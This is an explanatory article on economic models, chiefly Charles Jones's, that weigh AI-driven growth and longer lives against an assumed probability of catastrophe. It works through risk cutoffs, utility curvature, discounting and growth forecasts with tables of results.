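# How the Optimal Pace of AI Depends on the Assumed Probability of Catastrophe

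## The question the models ask and the quantities they use

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how quickly society should develop advanced artificial intelligence. The models compare AI's possible benefits, chiefly faster economic growth and longer lives, with the chance that it causes human extinction or an equally irreversible loss. That chance is the catastrophe probability, informally called p(doom). Nobody can measure it, so each model uses an assumed value to calculate whether society should press on, slow down, wait or stop.

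Small changes in the assumed probability of catastrophe can reverse the answer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. Under one common assumption about how people value extra income, society should run the AI for 40 years if it carries a 1 percent yearly chance of ending the world, but should never switch it on if the chance is 2 percent. Jones describes both percentages as "completely made up", and published estimates of the catastrophe probability run from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones does not offer the results as forecasts or policy advice. The results help show which assumptions drive the answer, and most of those assumptions concern a few quantities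 that nearly all the models share.

### The planner and expected welfare

Most of the models assume a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximize total expected welfare. This lets economists work out what would be best before they consider what companies and governments would actually do, which can differ a good deal. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the planner counts the loss from a catastrophe twice, because both rivals suffer it.

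The models assign each year of life a utility, a number that rises with how much a person can consume, and set the utility of being dead at zero. Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a year of life has a utility of 6 today and would have a utility of 8 with advanced AI. If adopting AI carries a 20 percent chance of extinction, its expected utility is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is better than 6. At a 30 percent chance, it is 5.6, which is worse. The two options are equal at 25 percent. This is the risk cutoff, the one-time risk above which adopting AI lowers expected welfare.

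A planner of this kind considers a one-in-ten chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse, and that building their view into the models could lower the cutoffs.

Welfare also arrives over time, and the models give later welfare less weight. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and government minister, sets out the standard form in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026):

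W = E ∫ exp(−ρt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt

Here u(cₜ) is the utility of consumption in year t, and ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which the weight on future welfare shrinks each year. Sₜ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction, and E averages over possible outcomes. An ordinary disaster lowers cₜ temporarily, whereas extinction makes every later term in the sum zero.

Discount rates that look modest have drastic effects over centuries. One life today counts as much as about 39 billion lives 500 years from now at a rate of 5 percent a year, and as much as about 145 at 1 percent. Leigh illustrates this by noting that a 5 percent rate makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people now alive. If welfare stays constant forever, the discount weights add up to 1/ρ, so extinction is a loss equal to 20 years of present welfare at a 5 percent rate and 100 years at 1 percent.

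A patient planner is not necessarily more cautious about AI. If AI's benefits last forever, as the losses from catastrophe do, a lower discount rate increases both in the same proportion. In Jones's 40-year calculation, the discount rate cancels out. It matters when gains and losses fall at different times, for instance when waiting harms people alive now but protects people born later.

### The value of a year of life

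The models compare extra income with a risk of death by using the value of a statistical life, a figure that governments use to judge safety rules. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains the figure with an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not on what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

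Jones divides the same $10 million by the 40 years a 40-year-old might still expect to live, which gives $250,000 a year. Annual consumption per person in the United States was about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of average consumption. This ratio, written v, appears in almost every result that follows from Jones's work. When v is higher, people would give up more income to avoid danger, so the planner accepts less risk.

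Jones's estimate of v is uncertain. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Putting the 2025 figure into Jones's arithmetic with nothing else changed gives a v of almost 9, but consumption has also grown, so the true difference must be smaller. A larger problem is that EPA derives its values from risk reductions of at most about 1 in 1,000 a year, while the AI models use extinction risks of several percent, sometimes a third. No survey or wage study covers gambles of that size for gains of that size, so the models rely on an assumption about the shape of utility.

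### Curvature and the ceiling on utility

An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The standard formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with log c in place of the fraction when γ = 1. The constant ū has a job to do. When γ is above 1 the fraction is negative, and without a positive constant the formula would rank being alive below being dead.

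If today's consumption is 1 and ū is chosen so that v = 6, utility is 6 + log c for γ = 1 and 7 − 1/c for γ = 2. At today's consumption, both functions give a utility of 6, and a small increase in consumption adds the same amount to each. As consumption grows, the first rises without limit, while the second stays below 7. The table applies the cutoff calculation above to each function, assuming that AI raises consumption once and permanently and that consumption stays constant without AI.

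| Consumption with AI (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Risk cutoff, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Risk cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.69 | 10% | 6.50 | 8% |
| 10 | 8.30 | 28% | 6.90 | 13% |
| 100 | 10.61 | 43% | 6.99 | 14% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything short of certain extinction | 7.00 | 14% |

For a doubling of income the choice of γ hardly matters. For the gains that people hope to get from advanced AI it matters enormously. (All these cutoffs are on the generous side, because ordinary growth would make people richer even without AI.)

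Utility has a ceiling in the γ = 2 column because each doubling of consumption adds half as much as the one before. The first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125. The endless series sums to 1, so utility rises from 6 towards 7 but never passes it. In general, each doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much as the previous one. When γ exceeds 1, these gains shrink and utility approaches the limit ū. When γ = 1, every doubling adds the same 0.69, so there is no limit. A planner with γ = 2 can therefore gain at most one unit of utility, however rich AI makes everyone, but could lose six.

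Economists mostly work with γ of 1 or more, but it is an open question whether any fixed curve of this family describes people well. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, used the historical rise in the value of a statistical life to infer how much better American lives have become. Their method suggests that lifetime utility may have grown more than fivefold since 1940, while the standard curves imply roughly a doubling. If the larger figure is right, the standard curves might also understate the benefits of further growth. But the estimate is fragile, since an interest rate 4 percentage points higher turns the fivefold gain into a loss of more than half.

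### Yearly hazard and one-time risk

The probability of catastrophe takes two forms in the models. A yearly hazard, δ, is the chance per year that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It suits a danger that lasts as long as the AI is running. A one-time risk is a probability that humanity faces only once, when it adopts or launches the technology.

A constant hazard δ that lasts for T years produces a total catastrophe probability of

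P = 1 − exp(−δT).

A hazard of 0.5 percent a year over 50 years gives a cumulative probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22 percent. Multiplying 0.5 percent by 50 would give 25 percent, which is too high because a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

The same formula converts a cumulative probability into a yearly hazard, but the answer depends on the time span. A 10 percent probability of catastrophe over ten years corresponds to a hazard of about 1.05 percent a year, while the same 10 percent over 75 years corresponds to about 0.14 percent a year. Jones's planner treats risks of 1 percent and 2 percent very differently, so a p(doom) quoted without a time span is not enough to determine the planner's choice in a model of this type. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics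 of existential risk* that focusing on cumulative risk instead of risk per period is one of the errors that have inflated estimates of the value of reducing risk. Readers of *The A.I. Dilemma* could make a related mistake, because Jones uses δ for a yearly hazard in one model and for a one-time risk in the other.

Whether a model treats the risk as a yearly hazard or a one-time event also affects what caution can achieve. Stopping early avoids all the risk from later years if the hazard recurs each year. A one-time risk at launch can be reduced only by not launching or by launching a safer system later, because slowing down after the launch has no effect on it.

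### Where the models came from

The framework is older than the current worry about AI. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asked how growth theory changes when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. A 2013 draft of the paper opens with what Jones calls a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation decides whether to do research. With a high probability, 1 − π, research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction ḡ. With a small probability π it kills everyone in that generation. To a close approximation, research is worth doing as long as

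ḡ > v · π / (1 − π).

Whether research continues then depends on how v changes as people get richer. If γ is below 1, v can stay constant, and a society that finds research worthwhile once will find it worthwhile forever. If γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, and society eventually becomes rich enough to stop research, which ends growth. For example, suppose a success raises consumption by 2 percent. With the same two curves as in the table, the planner tolerates a disaster risk of about 1 in 300 at today's income, whether γ is 1 or 2. When people are ten times richer, the tolerable risk falls to roughly 1 in 400 with γ = 1 and roughly 1 in 3,500 with γ = 2.

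Jones's fuller model lets scientists and workers move between producing consumer goods and producing life-saving goods such as medicines and seatbelts. Consumption growth never stops in this model, but it can slow sharply because richer societies choose to buy more safety. In one illustration, it falls from 4 percent to 1 percent.

In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this work from individual deaths to the end of civilisation. In a 2019 draft, the yearly hazard is proportional to C^ε · H^(−β), where C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. If both C and H double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). When β is larger than ε, growth lowers the hazard even if the share spent on safety stays fixed. When ε is larger, the hazard rises without limit under a fixed share, and the chance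 of surviving indefinitely is zero.

The share can change, however. As v rises with income, even a selfish and impatient population moves workers and scientists into safety. If ε exceeds β by a moderate amount, the hazard can rise and later fall, a period that Aschenbrenner, borrowing a phrase, calls a "time of perils". Faster growth then raises the danger early on but improves the odds of long-run survival, while stagnation lowers those odds. If ε exceeds β by enough and research quickly runs out of useful ideas, catastrophe may be unavoidable at any speed of growth.

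In a passage quoted in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats the world's handling of existential risk as one collective decision that maximises utility. This is a fair objection to the model's most important result, that the hazard falls because rich people want safety and get it. Competing states might want safety just as much and still fail to achieve it.

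### Four decisions

Later models keep most of these ingredients but differ in what the planner can choose. The simplest choice is whether to adopt AI at all, given a one-time risk. Models of this kind calculate a risk cutoff, the highest risk at which the planner should still adopt AI.

In a second kind of model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that carries a yearly risk of catastrophe. The planner stops when another year of growth is no longer worth the risk, which may mean never running the AI at all. Jones's paper contains one model of each kind.

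Neither allows the planner to wait for a safer system. Jones acknowledges this omission and notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and only then apply the cutoff. Timing models include the choice of when to launch. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the planner deploys once the value of AGI exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π, where π now stands for the probability that deployment goes safely, D for the loss each rival suffers in a catastrophe, and I for the cost of the investment. Leaving I aside, AGI must be worth about 0.22 D when the catastrophe probability is 10 percent and 2 D when it is 50 percent. If waiting makes deployment safer, this threshold falls over time. The same estimate of today's danger can therefore rule out AI in an adopt-or-not model but only delay it in a timing model.

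The remaining decision is how fast technology as a whole should advance. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the successor to the 2020 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that much of the literature treats a halt in technological progress as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, a halt leaves people exposed to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. In Jones's first model, by contrast, switching off the AI ends the danger.

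## Jones's first model: how long to run AI that carries a yearly risk of extinction

In the first model of Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a planner chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that carries a yearly risk of extinction, δ. Switching the AI off ends both the risk and economic growth. The paper was first released as a working paper in 2023, and the final version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

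### When to switch the AI off

Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at rate g, so after T years it is c = c₀ · exp(gT). Humanity survives those years with probability exp(−δT). Jones simplifies by making all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner picks T, humanity either dies out or survives, and survivors consume c every year from then on. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

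EU = exp(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀ · exp(gT)).

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Now consider one more year of AI. With probability δ everyone dies and loses u(c) a year, so the expected loss is δ · u(c). The extra year also raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner keeps the AI running while the gain exceeds the loss and switches it off when the two are equal. Dividing both by δ · c · u′(c) gives the main result:

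v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life for someone who consumes c. The AI should run until consumption reaches c*, the level at which a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio.

The condition produces a date for switching off because v rises as people get richer. A rich person has more to lose by dying and gets less out of another raise. With logarithmic utility, v(c) = ū + log c, which rises slowly. With γ above 1, v(c) = ū · c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), which rises much faster: roughly in line with consumption when γ = 2, and with its square when γ = 3. Solving for c* gives

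c* = exp(g/δ − ū) if γ = 1,

c* = [(g/δ + 1/(γ−1)) / ū]^(1/(γ−1)) if γ > 1,

and the AI runs for T* = log(c*/c₀) / g years. If v is already above g/δ at today's consumption, the planner never switches the AI on.

### Jones's numbers

Jones sets g at 10 percent a year, which is deliberately generous to AI. The United States has averaged about 2 percent for 150 years. In the kind of growth model Jones uses, growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, so reaching 10 percent would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Today's v is again 6, so the ceiling on utility, ū, is 6.5 when γ = 3. Jones tries two invented values for the hazard, 1 percent and 2 percent.

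At a yearly risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and the AI runs until v rises from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds only 0.69 to v, so this increase takes almost six doublings. After 40 years of growth at 10 percent, consumption is 55 times higher. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. The chance of extinction over those 40 years of AI growth is 1 − exp(−0.4), or one in three.

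With γ = 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The AI runs for 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, consumption rises by 27 percent and the AI runs for 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent. At a yearly hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the AI stays off whatever γ is.

Most of the fall from 40 years to 4.5 happens just above γ = 1. The same formula gives 22 years at γ = 1.1 and 8 years at γ = 1.5. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5 but cites no study. If that is about right, the 40-year answer applies to a planner who is considerably less risk-averse than most people.

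### The stopping point, and what happens below it

Jones fits every utility curve to v = 6 at today's consumption, so every planner makes the same decision about whether to start the AI. It stays off if δ is at or above g/v, which is 10/6, or 1.67 percent a year. The curvature γ affects only how long the AI runs when the hazard is below this threshold. Jones's two hazards give such different answers because one is below the threshold and the other is above it. Raising the hazard from 2 percent to 4 percent would change nothing, since the AI would stay off at both.

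The table applies Jones's formulas to a wider range of hazards, with g = 10 percent and v = 6.

| Yearly hazard | Years of use, γ = 1 | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk | Years of use, γ = 2 | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 7 × 10⁴⁰ | 61% | 26.7 | 14.4 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% | 11.0 | 3.0 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4.4% |
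| 1.5% | 6.7 | 1.9 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under logarithmic utility, the optimal number of years to run the AI is T* = 1/δ − v/g, where 1/δ is the average time until catastrophe if the AI ran forever and v/g is 60 years. When the yearly risk δ is 1 percent, the average time until catastrophe is 100 years and the planner runs the AI for 40. When δ is 0.5 percent, the average is 200 years and the planner runs it for 140.

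This planner accepts more total risk as the AI gets safer, which looks perverse. The optimal period of use, T*, is 1/δ minus 60 years, so halving the yearly hazard δ more than doubles it. As δ approaches zero, the 60 years become negligible, T* approaches 1/δ, and the total risk approaches 1 − exp(−1), or 63 percent. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and a year of growth at 10 percent adds 0.1 to it however rich people already are, so the planner always values further growth. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, the planner accepts a 61 percent chance of extinction in order to multiply consumption by a 41-digit number, though it is hard to say what such consumption would consist of.

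With γ = 2, the total risk of extinction that the planner accepts peaks at about 5.4 percent, when the yearly hazard is near 0.6 percent. It falls at lower hazards because utility is already close to its ceiling, so the planner has little reason to run safer AI for much longer. Total risk depends on g and δ only through their ratio, so the maximum is the same at any growth rate.

The jump between "40 years" and "never" also exaggerates how much is at stake near the stopping point. At a hazard of 1.5 percent, the best plan under logarithmic utility raises expected utility by only half a percent over leaving the AI off. At 1 percent, the gain is 12 percent, from 6 to 6.7, but with γ = 2 it is only 1.4 percent. The loss from overestimating the AI's safety can be larger than these gains. If the planner runs the AI for 40 years believing the hazard is 1 percent when it is really 2 percent, expected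 utility under logarithmic utility falls from 6 to 4.5. A planner with logarithmic utility who considers the two hazards equally likely and must fix T in advance would run the AI for about seven and a half years.

### The value of life, and whose life it is

The stopping point depends on the estimate of v in its denominator, which was 6. Jones's later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), keeps the $10 million value of a statistical life but uses 2023 consumption per person, $56,000 instead of $40,000. An American's remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption. Dividing that by 40 remaining years gives a v of about 4.5, which raises the stopping point to 2.2 percent a year. At a hazard of 2 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility would now run the AI for about five years, instead of never running it.

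The lower v comes from updating consumption but not the value of life. Updating both, to $56,000 for consumption and the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million for the value of life, gives a v of 6.3 and a stopping point of 1.6 percent. Six therefore still looks like a fair central value, but the answer of "never" at 2 percent is less secure than it sounds.

People with different incomes would also choose differently, and here curvature does affect whether the AI runs. Someone who consumes half the American average might see their consumption grow at the same 10 percent. With logarithmic utility, v is 5.3 and the stopping point is 1.9 percent, close to the average person's. With γ = 2, v is only 2.5 and the stopping point is 4 percent. For someone who consumes twice the average, the stopping point is 1.5 percent with logarithmic utility and 0.8 percent with γ = 2. So if γ =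 2, a hazard of 1 percent would be well worth taking for the poorer person but too high for the richer one.

Jones concludes that people in poor countries should generally be more willing to gamble on AI than people in rich ones. In the SIEPR article, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. This matters if the entrepreneurs choose T.

### How much growth AI might bring

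The yearly extinction risk at which the AI should stay off rises by a sixth of a percentage point for each percentage point of annual growth. If AI brought growth of 3 percent a year instead of 10, it would stay off at any yearly risk of 0.5 percent or more. Evidence about growth therefore matters as much to this model's result as evidence about danger, and at least some evidence about growth exists.

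AI has had little measurable effect on the economy so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent when the accompanying stock market boom is included. Both figures come from extra spending. Furman thinks higher productivity is beginning to add a little more, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find a small effect on productivity growth, and think the causes of its recent pickup probably predate generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. These estimates are therefore only weak evidence about g, which describes a future AI that makes discoveries by itself and has been adopted across the whole economy.

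Growth forecasts for such an AI vary widely, and most economists expect far less than 10 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI experts and other forecasters, from October 2025 to February 2026. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year. The median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent, in a scenario where AI by 2030 outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

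Doubts about the technology do not fully explain the low forecasts. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they still consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even growth of 4.7 percent would double incomes in 15 years.

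People who work in AI often expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent and beyond. Anthropic's own economists are more guarded. Korinek and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. According to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*, annual growth reaches 15 percent in that scenario, and in a milder one the economy grows at twice its normal rate. Simulations by the research organization RAND for 2025 to 2045 suggest that AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points.

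The next table shows what these growth rates imply in Jones's model, still with v = 6. The last two columns assume a yearly hazard of 0.5 percent.

| Growth while the AI runs | Stopping point (yearly hazard) | Years of use, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.42% | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5% | 0.58% | 29 | 3.8 |
| 4.5% | 0.75% | 67 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 1.67% | 140 | 11.0 |
| 15% | 2.5% | 160 | 9.9 |
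| 30% | 5% | 180 | 7.2 |

Faster growth always raises the income level at which it is best to stop using AI, but with γ = 2 it eventually shortens the period of use. At 30 percent growth, people become rich so quickly that after seven years further income is no longer worth the risk of extinction.

Much of the disagreement about g concerns bottlenecks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treats the economy as a large set of interdependent tasks, so whatever is essential and hard to improve limits output. Automating most tasks then makes the remaining ones scarce and expensive, and growth need not speed up. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet automated much work over 150 years, while American growth stayed at about 2 percent. Jones suggests that AI might only keep growth from slowing, although growth could explode if AI took over every research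 task. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows such an explosion, but they doubt that all of its preconditions will hold. These include fast automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on the goods that AI makes cheap.

A lower g does not necessarily weaken the case for AI, since growth and danger may come together. Jones remarks in the 2023 paper that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances where it could make people vastly richer. If AI brings growth of 3 percent and a yearly hazard of 0.3 percent, the ratio g/δ is 10, as in Jones's main example. A planner with logarithmic utility would again accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but the rise would take 133 years.

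### Growth without AI

The economy in Jones's model stands still when the AI is off, so AI gets the credit for all growth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year outside the period of use and spreads the risk over time. For an AI with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. (The starting figure is 37 and not 40 because Houlden uses γ = 1.01 in place of exactly 1.)

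The ordinary growth does the work here. Spreading the growth and the danger over time, with nothing else changed, leaves the condition v(c*) = g/δ exactly as it was, so Jones's decision to make everything happen at once turns out to be harmless. Adding ordinary growth at rate g₀ changes the condition, under logarithmic utility, to

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ.

This version counts only the growth that AI adds. The final term appears because extinction also destroys the income gains people would have had without AI. The discount rate no longer cancels out. With g = 10 percent, g₀ = 2 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI for 16 years at a discount rate of 5 percent (close to Houlden's figure), for 10 years at 2 percent, and not at all at 1 percent. A patient planner is more cautious here because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway.

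The stopping point also falls, and it now depends on the curvature of utility. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it is 1.25 percent a year for logarithmic utility and 0.9 percent for γ = 2, compared with 1.67 percent for both in the original model. With the 4.5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, it drops to about 0.4 percent even for logarithmic utility. I think the model's most serious simplification is its assumption that the economy stops growing without AI, which is a poor description of the alternative.

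Houlden also considers an AI that makes the population grow while it runs. Population growth at rate n offsets the hazard one for one, so the condition becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n). A hazard of 1 percent with population growth of 0.5 percent is equivalent to a hazard of 0.5 percent, so the planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40. If n is as large as δ, the planner never switches the AI off, even though a constant hazard makes eventual extinction certain. The average across all outcomes looks good only because the population is so large in the very unlikely outcomes where humanity survives. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to doubt the planner's method of averaging as well as the numbers.

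### A hazard that never changes

The hazard in Jones's model stays the same for as long as the AI runs. After driving 40 years of explosive growth, the AI is as dangerous as it was on its first day, although it would presumably be far more capable. Research does not make it safer either. A planner who faces a hazard of 2 percent therefore keeps the AI off permanently, even though a modest safety improvement that lowered the hazard below 1.67 percent would change the decision. Houlden finds that a pause can be worthwhile if it lowers the hazard quickly enough.

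Every period of use in the tables also assumes that the planner can switch the AI off, keep the income it has created and face no further danger from it. If nobody could turn the AI off and its hazard never fell, humanity would eventually die out, and the planner's best choice in Jones's model would be never to start using it.

All of these results take δ as given. Under its assumptions, the model gives a threshold of 1.67 percent a year, but we can't tell from the model whether the risk from real AI systems is above or below that. Jones's second model avoids assuming a hazard by solving for the largest one-time risk worth taking.

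## Jones's second model: the largest one-time risk worth taking

In the second model of *The AI Dilemma*, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk, δ, of killing everyone immediately. If humanity survives, people enjoy faster growth and possibly longer lives from then on. Jones solves for δ*, the largest risk worth taking.

### The cutoff formula

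The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year and discounts later years at rate ρ. Births add a fraction b to the population each year, deaths remove a fraction m, and consumption per person grows at rate g. Population growth works against discounting, because a larger future population gives later years more weight. The two combine into one effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m. With today's consumption set at 1 and γ above 1, welfare per person now alive is

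U(g, m) = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1) · (r + (γ − 1)g)].

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone enjoyed the maximum utility, ū, from the start. The second is the shortfall while people are still getting richer. Faster growth can only shrink the shortfall, whereas lower mortality reduces r, which enlarges the first term.

The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) · U(with AI) is larger than U(without AI). Setting the two equal gives

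δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

Jones keeps v at 6. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, whatever their age, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent, so r is 2 percent. AI either raises growth to 10 percent a year or makes consumption infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. AI also either leaves mortality unchanged or halves it to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

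For γ = 2, ū is 7. Welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With 10 percent growth and unchanged mortality, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Jones's full results are as follows.

| γ | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality unchanged | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
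| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth. When mortality doesn't change, the cutoff for infinite consumption simplifies to

δ* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v] · 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r],

where g₀ is growth without AI. For γ = 2, the first fraction is 1/7, or 14 percent, which is the cutoff when the economy would otherwise stand still. The second fraction is one half, because ordinary growth of 2 percent would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. Jones told SIEPR that 10 percent growth would be just as good as a singularity. That is a slight exaggeration, since at γ = 2 it delivers two-thirds of the gain.

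Slower growth lowers these cutoffs further. At 4.5 percent growth, which Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, the formula gives cutoffs of 2.9 percent for γ = 2 and 1.2 percent for γ = 3 if mortality stays the same. If mortality halves, the γ = 2 cutoff is still 28 percent. Once AI also lengthens lives, the speed of growth hardly matters in this model, although it mattered a great deal in the first.

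### Why longer lives count for so much

Halving mortality cuts r from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. At γ = 2, the first term of the welfare formula then rises from 350 to 467, a gain of 117. Infinite consumption can add at most 25. An AI that halved mortality without raising growth would have a cutoff of 26 percent at γ = 2 and 25 percent at γ = 3, so the health gain accounts for nearly all of Jones's cutoffs of 29.0 and 26.5 percent.

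Jones explains this by saying that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption can raise utility only up to a ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility. In later slides, Jones says bluntly that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters.

The formula gives the same cutoffs for a self-interested person who has a 1 percent chance of dying each year and discounts their own future at 1 percent, because their r is also 2 percent. Halving that person's mortality raises the discounted value of their remaining life by a third, so the largest chance of immediate death worth accepting for it is a quarter.

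It is less clear whether humanity should reason as an individual does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that people may reasonably accept more risk of their own death than of human extinction, because families and societies continue after individual deaths. They cite work in evolutionary theory finding that natural selection should make creatures more averse to risks that strike everyone together. The cutoffs are sensitive to how the planner weighs extinction. Counting it as an additional loss, equal to all the welfare humanity could expect without AI, would lower the 29 percent cutoff to 17 percent.

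### Less discounting and a growing population

Jones next gives the future more weight in the planner's decision by lowering ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. This calculation assumes that AI brings infinite consumption.

| γ | ρ − b = 1%, mortality unchanged | ρ − b = 1%, mortality halved | ρ − b = −0.45%, mortality unchanged | ρ − b = −0.45%, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
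| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

Without health gains, a more patient planner is more cautious, as in the first model once ordinary growth is added. The cutoff approaches zero as r does.

If AI brings health gains, a planner with the same patience would accept any extinction risk below 91 percent. The effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so a constant stream of welfare is worth 11 times as much with AI. The planner would therefore accept any risk below 10 in 11 to obtain it.

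This result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant when mortality falls, which makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. The population is 2.7 times larger after 200 years than it would have been, and about 150 times larger after 1,000 years. A patient planner who adds up everyone's welfare gives great weight to those extra people, most of whom would be born centuries from now.

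Jones acknowledges the concern but argues that the assumption is unimportant. In another example, the same number of people are born every year, everyone lives to a fixed age, and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent, which is still far below 91 percent. Longer lives can justify a large risk under either assumption, but the most extreme figures require a population that keeps growing faster.

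The planner in the main model values longer lives only because they make the population larger. If families had fewer children as lives lengthened, so that the population followed the same path, halving mortality wouldn't change the cutoff. The blogger harsimony therefore replaces births and deaths with population growth alone. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the cutoff is 52 percent when welfare rises in proportion to population. It falls to 36 percent when welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8 percent when extra people count for even less.

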